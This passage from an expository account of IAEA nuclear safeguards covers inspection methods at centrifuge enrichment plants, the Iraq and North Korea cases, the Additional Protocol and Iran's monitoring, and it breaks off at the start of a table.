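A plant that takes in 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year receives about 35 tonnes of uranium-235. One significant quantity in low-enriched uranium, 75 kg of uranium-235, is about 0.2 per cent of that. With the same alarm settings as in the reprocessing example, inspectors could reliably detect this loss only if the annual balance had a standard deviation of no more than about 23 kg, or 0.06 per cent of the uranium-235 received. That precision is hard to achieve, even though an enrichment plant has no dissolved fuel or chopped metal tubes to measure.

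Better measurements would not reveal undeclared production, because unrecorded uranium does not appear in the material balance. Inspectors therefore need evidence about the machines and pipes as well as the cylinders.

### Why owners kept inspectors out

The owners had reason to hide their centrifuges, because a good design was a valuable trade secret. They also worried that an inspector might learn enough to help another country build a plant, so that inspections would spread the technology they were meant to control. This worry was reasonable, since only a limited group of countries had centrifuges until a network that started in Pakistan changed that, as Boyer notes in a 2014 lecture, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*.

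The dispute reached a crisis at the Almelo plant in the Netherlands, which belonged to Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, an IAEA official named Demetrius recalls that his inspectors asked to enter the plant after the comprehensive agreement with EURATOM's members came into force, and were refused. They could work outside, but he points out that they could not give assurances about diversion or higher enrichment from there.

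The governments could have kept inspectors out of the cascade hall and limited them to measuring what went in and out and watching the perimeter. This would have protected the centrifuge designs well, but inspectors would have had to infer from outside whether anyone had changed the piping.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study of American, British and German government documents, finds that fundamental disagreements among states and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a model approach for more than a decade.

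### The negotiations

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 with six countries that held centrifuge technology: Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and EURATOM also took part. The participants wanted credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information without burdening operators too much, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984), which draws on the project's own text. Menzel had led the American delegation.

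Even getting all the parties to agree to talk had been hard. In the late 1970s the United States had promoted an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and other governments suspected that its real aim was to stop countries without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel. A new American interest in inspecting enrichment plants could look like another attempt to do this.

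West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about the purpose of safeguards under the NPT, specifically whether they should address undeclared material and activities. The 1971 model agreement offered some support to each side because it covered material broadly but kept routine access within narrow limits.

The participants left this question unsettled and worked on practical measures instead. They agreed on some that seemed to imply a common policy, though they had none. Access to the cascade hall probably helped them agree, because a government could describe it as a check on the declared design, while the same visit might also reveal undeclared enrichment.

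The American paper *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, April 1981) shows how the experts compared different degrees of access. Its example was a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. Each of the plant's eight process buildings would hold 48 cascades, with the floor so full of machines and pipes that only the central aisle would be reasonably clear.

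For fixed radiation monitors, the paper considers three arrangements:

- Inspectors install the monitors, service them and check them in person.
- Inspectors install them or supervise the work, plant staff replace sealed parts when necessary, and inspectors check the monitors remotely.
- Plant staff install and service the monitors, and inspectors do all their checking remotely.

Nobody had experience with the last arrangement. Inspectors could carry portable instruments through the hall or wait outside while plant staff made the measurements. If they waited outside, they would need a way to verify where each instrument had been and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most technically difficult and might not be feasible.

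They combined the instruments, locations and degrees of access into 290 possibilities, judged 84 of them feasible, and narrowed these to 14 preliminary strategies and then to 10 examples for further study. Of the measures they selected, which included radiation monitors, only visual inspection could check whether the plant's layout matched its declared design. This is a strong argument for letting inspectors in.

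The comparison shows why better instruments alone could not easily settle the dispute, because a radiation monitor can show that the gas in one pipe has a low enrichment but cannot rule out other pipes. It does not prove that access was indispensable, because the assessments came from a small group of experts, sometimes with very limited experimental evidence, and Gordon and colleagues had left strategies without access for a later stage of the project.

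Walker finds that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had great difficulty agreeing on a joint position in the project's first year, and sometimes could not agree at all. By late 1981 the Dutch government was threatening to make its own arrangement with the inspectorates for Almelo. The British and Germans feared that such an arrangement would go against their national positions.

Joint ownership of Urenco therefore probably slowed the negotiations. Walker still thinks it was worth having, because a plant run by several countries has non-proliferation value of its own, and the three partners eventually agreed to let inspectors into the hall. His judgement is plausible but hard to test, because a separate Dutch agreement might have given inspectors access sooner or left Urenco's plants under different rules.

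The project concluded on 4 February 1983. The participants chose limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) for the cascade halls and inspections in the rest of the plant. The conference paper *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the approach was meant to apply equally to all holders of the technology. Britain and the United States also committed to it, although the NPT did not require them to.

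The agreement still needed detailed arrangements for each plant. In the mid-1980s the IAEA said these were under negotiation and that it had no practical experience with the model. Demetrius, who also worked on this stage, remembers resolving implementation problems as a separate task after the governments had agreed on the approach.

### How unannounced access works

LFUA lets IAEA inspectors enter the cascade hall at short notice, but only a limited number of times and under rules that protect the technology. A visit works as follows:

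1. The agency, the government and the operator agree beforehand on procedures and usually on a route through the hall. The operator can keep very sensitive design documents at the plant, in a store under both IAEA and state seals.
2. Inspectors choose a time at random and ask to enter. The operator must admit them within two hours.
3. They walk through the hall and compare the pipes, valves and connections with the declared design. They look for changes to the cascade, undeclared pipes leaving the area, and equipment for adding or withdrawing gas.
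4. They can measure gamma rays at header pipes, which collect gas from many machines, to check that the uranium is not highly enriched. In some plants they can also take samples of the gas.

Boyer puts the frequency at 4 to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. The terms can also change. When Iran increased enrichment at its Fordow plant in late 2024, it agreed to more frequent and intense safeguards there (Murphy 2024, *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports*).

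The two-hour limit is a compromise that gives staff time to put sensitive equipment out of sight but is presumably too short for them to rebuild a cascade's piping. The IAEA advises operators to use curtains or covers only when they cannot protect a secret by keeping inspectors away from a particular spot. Inspectors need to follow a header pipe by eye from where they measure it back to the cascade. If a cover hides part of the pipe, they cannot be sure they have measured the right one.

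Visits to the hall can't by themselves meet the agency's goal of detecting a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, which the IAEA (2025) restated in a letter to Iran. If four visits a year fall at random, the chance of at least one in any given month is about 28 per cent. With twelve visits it is about 63 per cent. The system as a whole has a better chance of detection than these figures suggest, because inspectors also visit the rest of the plant, usually every month, and altered piping might still be there at the next visit.

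Outside the cascade hall, inspectors verify the full inventory once a year and check the cylinders that have arrived, have left the process or are ready to leave the plant. The agency wants every cylinder to be available for checking and verifies at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random. If ten cylinders in a large group did not match their records, a random 20 per cent sample would include at least one of them about 89 per cent of the time. Inspectors would then need instruments accurate enough to detect the difference.

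The safeguards approach has spread with centrifuge technology. Boyer and colleagues report that the treaties covering Urenco's plant in New Mexico and the Georges Besse II plant in France call for IAEA safeguards equivalent to those at the British, Dutch and German plants.

### The gap for undeclared uranium

The biggest weakness of the 1983 approach was its handling of undeclared production. Boyer and colleagues judge that it dealt explicitly with diversion and high enrichment but did not adequately cover an operator who brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it to the normal level and removed it. During such an operation the piping could look normal and the gas would have its usual enrichment, so neither a visual check nor a gamma measurement would necessarily detect it.

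The Americans had included this kind of production in their 1981 paper, so the participants knew about it. The gap is consistent with the German and Japanese doubts about whether safeguards should address undeclared activities. It may also have had a practical cause. To watch for additional cylinders, inspectors would have needed to be in the plant much more often or to have equipment that could do it for them.

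In 2006, the IAEA addressed the problem with a new model approach that includes randomly timed inspections and a *mailbox*, a secure computer into which the operator enters information about the plant every day. The operator cannot change an entry later, and keeps cylinders on site for an agreed period. When inspectors arrive, they compare the latest entries with the cylinders they find.

Random inspections make the mailbox much more useful because the operator has already made the day's entry when the inspector arrives and can no longer change it. An operator who knew the inspection date could correct the records just beforehand. The agency had previously used this method at fuel fabrication plants.

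Inspectors could count the cylinders connected to the process and compare the number with the mailbox entry, but uranium hexafluoride cylinders did not have unique identifiers that inspectors could rely on. A correct count therefore showed that the expected number was connected at that moment, but not whether they were the declared cylinders or what had been connected the day before.

### Swipe samples and enrichment monitors

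Since 1996 inspectors have also checked dust for highly enriched uranium, a method the IAEA adopted as it strengthened safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Enrichment plants leak very little gas. Boyer and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.1 kg a year at large plants. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form particles no more than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on surfaces. Inspectors wipe them up with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure their enrichment.

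The measurements are so sensitive that contamination is a serious problem. An inspector who handled highly enriched fuel at a research reactor the day before could bring particles into the enrichment plant on his clothes. Inspectors therefore take swipes of themselves before they start. They work in pairs. One wipes the surface, while the other handles the clean supplies and bags and never touches a used cloth. They take at least four swipes for each sample.

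The IAEA and Urenco tested swipe sampling at a new cascade hall in Capenhurst, England, which started up in 1997. They began sampling when the hall contained only natural uranium and continued as it reached full production, with enrichment of up to 5.1 per cent. A plant sampled from the start has a known baseline, which makes an unexpected particle easier to interpret. At an older plant, such a particle might come from past operations or contaminated equipment.

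Swipes can reveal high enrichment that took place between visits, while a gamma measurement covers only the gas in the pipe at the time. But shipping and analyzing swipes takes at least a month, which uses up the whole detection period for highly enriched uranium. Swipes are also less suited to finding undeclared production at normal enrichment, because most of the particles would look like those from declared production. Laboratories may sometimes be able to tell that the uranium came from a different source by measuring rarer isotopes, such as uranium-234 and uranium-236.

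Boyer and colleagues assessed new devices that would continuously collect particles from the air, and a laser instrument that could measure the particles' enrichment at the plant. These on-site results might be less accurate than a laboratory's, but they could prompt inspectors to take a full set of swipes and request urgent analysis. In 2013 the collector for the laser system still lacked a tamper-indicating enclosure, so inspectors could not yet have trusted it while they were away.

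Monitors on the pipes give faster results. Inspectors can use one type, the portable cascade header enrichment monitor, during a visit. Another, the continuous enrichment monitor (CEMO), stays on the pipe and works between visits. Both use radiation to check that the gas inside is not highly enriched.

CEMO gave several false alarms at Capenhurst, and a Urenco representative told Boyer in 2012 that the company had more confidence in swipes. This is one conversation with an operator that had to host the equipment, so it is weak evidence of how well CEMO would detect a real violation. Still, false alarms matter a great deal when an alarm suggests that a country is making weapon material. The IAEA notes that by 2019 Urenco had removed the monitors and was waiting for a replacement.

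### Continuous weighing at Georges Besse II

The most ambitious addition so far is at Georges Besse II, a very large plant in southern France run by Orano. Inspectors originally came every month, and the operator had to hold cylinders between visits for them to check, which took a great deal of work at a plant of that size. In 2008 the operator, the French authorities, EURATOM and the IAEA began developing a system that would use the plant's own measurements. The IAEA started using it in November 2020 (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021, *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*).

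Each cylinder connected to the process stands on load cells, which are electronic scales. The inspectors' server receives the weights every ten minutes, along with results from the scales used for accounting and from instruments that measure enrichment. Software then checks whether the uranium entering the process matches the product and tails leaving it.

The software can use the same data to check enrichment. If 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, it contains about 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If 880 kg comes out as tails at 0.25 per cent, those tails contain 2.2 kg. The other 120 kg must then contain about 4.9 kg of uranium-235, an enrichment of 4.1 per cent. The software can compare this result with the enrichment the operator declared for the product cylinder.

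Continuous weighing also helps detect undeclared feed. If someone connected an undeclared cylinder to a monitored feed station, its weight would fall as the gas flowed out, and the amounts entering and leaving would no longer match the declaration. Previously, inspectors could check only the number of connected cylinders, and only during a visit. Vial and colleagues say the chance of detecting production from undeclared feed is now dramatically higher, but they give no figure.

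The system also sends inspectors readings at agreed intervals instead of a direct signal from the load cells, because more detailed data could reveal how the centrifuges perform. A one-way link lets data pass to the inspectors' equipment but not back into the plant's controls, which protects Orano from cyberattack through the inspectors' system. However, the inspectors have to rely on data that has already passed through the operator's equipment.

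For this reason, inspectors still make unannounced visits. They check which feed stations are occupied and take samples to confirm that the data recorded while they were away is genuine. They also still inspect the cascade hall, because the load cells only cover the stations where they are installed, and inspectors have to check that there are no other stations.

The IAEA has cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 per cent, while EURATOM has kept its effort the same and maintains the system. The data also let inspectors check long periods when Covid-19 travel restrictions kept them away. These are good results, though they come from the organisations that built and use the system. And France, like the United States at West Valley, already had nuclear weapons, so it had little reason to deceive the inspectors.

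Vial and colleagues think other enrichment plants could use the same software. Collecting data close to the load cells was expensive because of the cybersecurity it required, so they suggest taking it from a plant's central control system instead. That would put more of the operator's equipment between the scales and the inspectors, who might then have to spend more time at the plant checking that the data is authentic.

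## Iraq, North Korea and the search for undeclared plants

Seals, scales and swipe samples help only at plants that inspectors know about. In 1991 the IAEA learned that Iraq, whose declared reactors it had been inspecting for years, had also secretly built enrichment plants in places where nobody had looked. A year later its inspectors worked out that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They knew where to look, but the government would not let them in.

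### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. Its declared nuclear material was at Tuwaitha, a research centre south-east of Baghdad with a Soviet research reactor, a smaller French one, a fuel store and a fuel laboratory. Israeli aircraft had destroyed a larger French reactor there, Osirak, in 1981. Some of the reactor fuel was highly enriched uranium. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and compared it with the records. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all the fuel in place.

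They were right about that, but in August 1990 Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from this fuel and make one weapon from it in 1991. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995. The IAEA estimates that turning such material into weapon components takes from weeks to a few months, so inspectors who visited every six months could easily have arrived too late.

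After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. No safeguards agreement had ever included that right, and Iraq accepted it only because it had lost the war. Inspectors began work in May 1991. In late June a team tried to stop a convoy of trucks leaving a military site near Falluja. Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed large magnet parts on the trucks. Iraq admitted in July that it had an enrichment programme.

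The parts came from calutrons, which use a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, and few specialists expected anyone to build them again. Iraq had started installing them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing centrifuges with foreign help. By 1991 it had produced only small amounts of enriched uranium, well short of a significant quantity.

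Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were undeclared sites. Iraqi scientists had done much of the early calutron research at Tuwaitha, a declared site, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter. They had also irradiated undeclared uranium in the safeguarded Soviet reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium.

### Missing rights and unused rights

Iraq failed to declare some of the uranium it was obliged to declare, and the IAEA's Board found in July 1991 that it had broken its agreement. The standards of 1990 had given inspectors no way to notice the undeclared uranium. Von Knebel's *Case Study*, a review of IAEA safeguards, says Iraq was in theory fully compliant by those standards, but that is true only of the fuel it declared.

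Part of the reason was legal. On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to the strategic points in declared plants. Comprehensive agreements cover nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to report the magnets and centrifuge parts it was buying and making. The full safeguards procedures also do not apply to uranium at the stage Iraq produced it at al-Qaim, where it extracted uranium from phosphate ore. A state did not have to send design information until 180 days before a new plant received nuclear material, so a government could legally keep a half-built plant like Ash Sharqat secret for years.

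The agency had also never used its power to request a special inspection at an undeclared site. It evaluated each plant separately, and nobody was responsible for checking whether a country's imports and research fit the small programme it had declared. It did not use satellite images, and governments rarely shared intelligence with it. More sharing might not have helped much in this case, because foreign intelligence services had also missed the calutrons.

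Member states shared the blame for these habits with the inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that they had implicitly given the agency the easier job of making sure that nobody misused known plants, and had not given it the political support or money to search for hidden ones. They had allowed its budget no real growth since 1985.

At Tarmiya, the lack of information was probably a bigger obstacle than the legal limits. The agency could have asked to visit under its existing agreement, but it would have needed a reason and had none. The legal limits mattered more at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already on the site but were not free to enter the next building.

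Fischer observes that countries with advanced industries kept the IAEA at a distance when nuclear energy was going well and agreed to give it a larger role when something went badly wrong. The first test of its new role came almost at once.

### Plutonium of the wrong age

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not sign its safeguards agreement until January 1992. In its initial report, on 4 May 1992, it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly 1 per cent of a significant quantity. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in March 1990. The rods came from a small natural-uranium reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and the separation took place in a large building there, a reprocessing plant that the government called a radiochemical laboratory.

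The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and swipes from the equipment. Laboratories could then date the separation. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, and it starts to build up again from zero. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, then:

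**years since separation = (14.3 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + R)**

Plutonium with five americium atoms for every hundred of plutonium-241 was separated about a year ago, and plutonium with sixteen was separated about three years ago. The samples from North Korea pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample would have given the same date.

A second comparison, between the plutonium product and the waste, also failed. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of heavier isotopes in its plutonium. When operators process a batch, traces of its plutonium end up in the waste, so the product and the waste should have the same mixture of isotopes. In the North Korean samples they did not match, which meant that some of the waste must have come from plutonium that the inspectors had not seen.

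North Korea had declared about 90 grams of plutonium, and within months inspectors could show from specks of it that the declaration was false. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the IAEA took these samples in places that the United States would almost certainly never have been able to visit. But inspectors could not tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

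### The refused inspection

The agency needed more waste to estimate the quantity. Removing plutonium leaves fission products behind, and their amount shows how much fuel the operator has processed. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores, one of which appeared to have been buried and landscaped. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

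On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both. Under the 1971 model agreement, if the agency considers a state's information, including its explanations, inadequate, it can ask for access to more information or to places outside the routine ones. It must consult the state, which has to agree to the access. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the Board can declare the inspection essential and call on the state to allow it. If the state still refuses, the Board can report the state to the Security Council.

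The agency went through every one of these steps:

- On 25 February, after members had seen the photographs, the Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors and gave it a month.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.
- On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.
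- On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China abstained.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still did not open the two sites.

Inspectors could also reconstruct the history by measuring the fuel still in the reactor, which would show whether it was the original load or a replacement. They wanted to select and measure some of the rods as the operator unloaded them, but in May and June 1994 the operator unloaded the core, about 8,000 rods, too quickly and in too much disorder for them to do so. North Korea then left the IAEA, though not the NPT.

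In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plants at Yongbyon, and the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to let them settle whether plutonium was missing from its 1992 declaration until much of the reactor project was complete. The deal collapsed in 2002, before the project got that far. It had given a reactor contract to a government that refused a special inspection, but it was defensible because it kept the 8,000 rods from being reprocessed for eight years. Those rods contained far more plutonium than anyone thought was missing from the declaration.

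The IAEA has had no access to North Korea since 2009 and observes it mainly by satellite, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports. In November 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

The IAEA has rarely used special inspections. In 1992 Romania's new government requested one itself, to expose a small plutonium experiment conducted under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit the site only once, but the agency did not request a special inspection. A request that a government is likely to refuse can lead to a public confrontation, which the agency has to rely on the Security Council to win.

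The search went differently in South Africa because the government cooperated. The country joined the NPT in 1991 and announced in 1993 that it had built six bombs and dismantled them. It gave inspectors access to its old plants and their operating records, so they could compare the amount of enriched uranium it declared with the amount the plants should have produced. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial by an American non-profit, lists South Africa with Iraq and North Korea as the cases that convinced governments the agency needed more tools.

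### What the agency could change by itself

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme, known as 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. IAEA staff divided the proposals into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent from each state. Some changes had already started.

| Measure | Date | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections at undeclared places | Board confirmed the right in 1992 | Existing agreements |
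| Design information before construction | 1992 | Existing agreements, through their detailed arrangements |
| Satellite images and information from other governments | 1990s | Existing agreements |
| Environmental samples at places already open to inspectors | 1996 | Existing agreements |
| Declarations on mines, research and equipment | 1997 | Additional Protocol |
| Short-notice access beyond strategic points | 1997 | Additional Protocol |
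| Environmental samples elsewhere in the country | 1997 | Additional Protocol |

The change to design information was made in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, the technical annexes that each state negotiates with the agency. The old version set the 180-day deadline. Under the modified version, a state must inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a plant. This gives inspectors years to plan and makes an undeclared construction site a violation in itself. Before 1992, if a half-finished plant was discovered, the government could say it had been about to report it. Every state with significant nuclear activities eventually accepted the new version, though Iran announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one.

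Environmental sampling grew out of inspections in Iraq, where particles of enriched uranium remained after the Iraqis had removed the machines. The agency tested the method in several countries before making it routine. The 1971 model agreement already let inspectors use other objective methods once they were proven, so the agency needed no new authority to take samples where inspectors already had access. At Tuwaitha, they could have swiped surfaces in the reactors, the store and the fuel laboratory, and might have picked up particles that scientists had carried on their clothes from the calutron buildings. They could not have taken samples at Tarmiya, because they had no access to the site.

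The use of outside information was more contentious. North Korea objected that the agency was relying on intelligence from the United States, an enemy state. The objection has some force because a government can choose which photographs to hand over, and the agency cannot always check how the government obtained them. In this case, the agency's own samples supported the same suspicion. The agency no longer has to depend on governments for pictures. It acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It still needs other states for information about purchases, defectors or plans. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1995 that the agency is not an intelligence organisation, and that its success would depend on what governments shared and how well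 its staff could evaluate that information.

### The Additional Protocol

The Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in May 1997, and each government can accept or refuse it.

Under the wider declarations, a state must report the location, capacity and yearly output of its uranium mines and concentration plants, and any holding of more than 10 tonnes of impure uranium. It must describe every building on a nuclear site, including those without nuclear material. It must report fuel-cycle research, even if it uses no uranium. It must also report its fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years, its exports of listed equipment, and where and on what scale companies make certain equipment, including centrifuge rotor tubes, assembled centrifuges and the separators used in calutrons. The reporting on manufacturing reverses part of the bargain of 1971, when EURATOM's members limited safeguards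 to nuclear material, although the state reports only the scale of production and does not have to account for each centrifuge.

The new form of access is called *complementary access*. Inspectors who are already on a nuclear site can ask to see any building there with two hours' notice, and sometimes less, while other places require 24 hours' notice. The agency cannot use this right as a second routine inspection, because the protocol forbids it to check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It needs a purpose, such as checking a site for undeclared activities, resolving an inconsistency, or confirming that a closed plant really is closed. The state can arrange *managed access*, for example by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon.

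At a place the state has never declared, inspectors may ask to take environmental samples, which is a somewhat narrower power than the snap inspections newspapers often describe. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, perhaps at an adjacent place. If the samples or a refusal raise new questions, the agency can still ask for a special inspection. The Board would have to separately approve sampling the air or soil over a whole region, and it has never done so.

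Under the protocol, inspectors could have entered Iraq's calutron laboratories at Tuwaitha with two hours' notice. Iraq would also have had to declare al-Qaim, and the agency could have asked where the uranium went. Iraq would have left Tarmiya out of its declarations, as it had before, and inspectors would have needed a lead to go there. The protocol would still have made a false declaration more difficult, because Iraq would have had to describe its mines, factories and research in more detail and keep that account consistent with its trade records, with published papers and with what inspectors saw.

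### How the agency judges a whole state

The IAEA now draws a conclusion about each state once a year. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, it can reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its staff must first find no sign that anyone diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Without a protocol, the IAEA concludes at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

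At the end of 2025, 138 states had both agreements, and the agency had reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. It was still evaluating the other 63. Evaluating whether something is absent takes a long time. In 2006 the agency had reached that conclusion for 32 of 75 states, so the proportion rose from about 43 to 54 per cent in nineteen years.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the method for planning the checks. A group of specialists for each state starts with an *acquisition path analysis*. They list the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, break each path into steps, and estimate how long it would take. Paths of two years or less count as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and the rest as long term. To keep the estimates consistent,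 experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model of an undeclared plant, with standard processing times and a list of the industry and skills needed to build it.

A country with power reactors and no other nuclear industry might, for example, remove spent fuel from a pool and process it in a secret plant. Inspectors count fuel assemblies at the pool, which is a declared site. The agency looks for the secret plant in satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and through complementary access. Staff set a target for detecting each step. As an illustration, if the chance of detecting the diversion were 50 per cent, and the chance of finding the plant were 40 per cent and independent of the first, the chance of missing both would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. The chance of detecting at least one would therefore be 70 per cent. Short paths and those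 that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, enrichment or reprocessing get higher targets and more inspections.

Analysts can calculate the chance that a random count will fail to detect a missing fuel assembly, but they have no comparable formula for the chance that inspectors will miss a building they don't know exists. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that every safeguards system involves some subjectivity, and that nobody can ever establish compliance definitively.

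### The charge of discrimination

That subjectivity worries some governments. Under the old rules, inspectors treated identical plants the same way in every country, but now the effort at a plant also depends on the country it is in. Von Knebel writes that this conflicts with the principle of non-discrimination, which had helped make safeguards acceptable, and reports accusations that the agency was overreaching. Russia objected most strongly in the years after 2012, fearing that officials would rely on Western intelligence and judge countries by their politics.

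The IAEA answers that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination". It bases its targets on a state's technical abilities, the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion it has already reached about the state, not on friendly relations with a powerful country. Under the 1971 model itself, the agency is supposed to concentrate on material from which someone could readily make a weapon. Staff also gain no new rights this way, because they can choose only from the measures in the state's own agreement.

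The old system also gave countries very unequal attention. It applied the same rules to equivalent plants, so inspectors went mostly to countries with a great deal of declared material, while Iraq, where the danger was greater, received two visits a year.

The technical criteria answer much of the complaint. Russia and Brazil, both wary of expanding the agency's powers, helped define the model plant, which also weakens the complaint. But the criteria do not settle how staff should weigh a tip from a foreign government, and bias would most easily enter there. Most of the evidence so far also comes from easy cases. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its refined method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion, and for almost all of them the number of inspections stayed the same or fell. It still has to adapt the method for states without that conclusion or without a protocol,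 whose governments are more likely to object to the result.

### States without a protocol

At the end of June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The 144 include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, whose protocols are narrower.

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list as of the end of 2024, has no entry for Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria or Venezuela. Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia had signed protocols but not brought them into force. Iran signed in 2003, applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016, and stopped in February 2021.

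Among these states, Brazil is the most important one with both an enrichment plant and a good record with inspectors. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for safeguards because it believes a voluntary measure should not become an obligation. South Africa, which also once had enrichment plants, wants every state to join but agrees that joining is voluntary. Brazil is right that the law does not require it to join, but unless it does, the agency can give no assurance about undeclared activities there, however well its declared plants do in inspections.

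Saudi Arabia is now testing whether a partial substitute for the Additional Protocol is enough. In July 2026 it reached an agreement with the United States that would let it enrich uranium but does not require the protocol. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that Grossi called the protocol the "ideal setup" in September, but said the agency would get very similar powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing.

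By November the terms were clearer. According to The Jerusalem Post, inspectors could go anywhere on a covered site with two hours' notice if they were already there, or 24 hours' notice if they were not. Grossi called this "very satisfactory". He was also running for UN Secretary-General and needed at least to avoid an American veto. The notice periods match those in the protocol, but the access applies only to declared sites. In Iraq, such terms would have let inspectors into the calutron laboratories at Tuwaitha but not into Tarmiya.

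## Iran's enrichment programme and the loss of monitoring

Under a 2015 deal with six other governments, Iran gave IAEA inspectors more access than the Additional Protocol requires of any country. They monitored its uranium from the mill onwards and counted centrifuge parts before assembly. Iran began withdrawing this access in February 2021. By November 2026, inspectors were visiting only one nuclear power station, and the agency did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was.

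### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant near Natanz. The plant had room for more than 50,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Building it did not clearly break Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran was still under the old 180-day rule in Code 3.1. But inspectors later established that Iran had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, which did break the agreement.

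In 2003 Iran accepted the stricter version, under which the duty to report a new site starts with the decision to build it, but it dropped this version in March 2007. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA about a second enrichment site, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they already knew about it.

Iran said it had declared Fordow early, since the plant was more than 180 days from receiving uranium. The IAEA replied that one side could not cancel an agreed arrangement alone. Iran also said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to put a plant there, but satellite images showed construction in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the stricter rule applied. Iran answered that the tunnels had originally had another purpose.

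### What the 2015 deal added

In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep a stock of at most 300 kg, run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, and stop enrichment at Fordow.

Inspectors could check most of these limits with ordinary safeguards methods. Monitoring uranium concentrate and centrifuge manufacture was new, as standard agreements barely cover either. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, lists how long many of the commitments were to last.

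| What inspectors checked | With an Additional Protocol | Under the 2015 deal | Agreed length |
|---|---|---|---|
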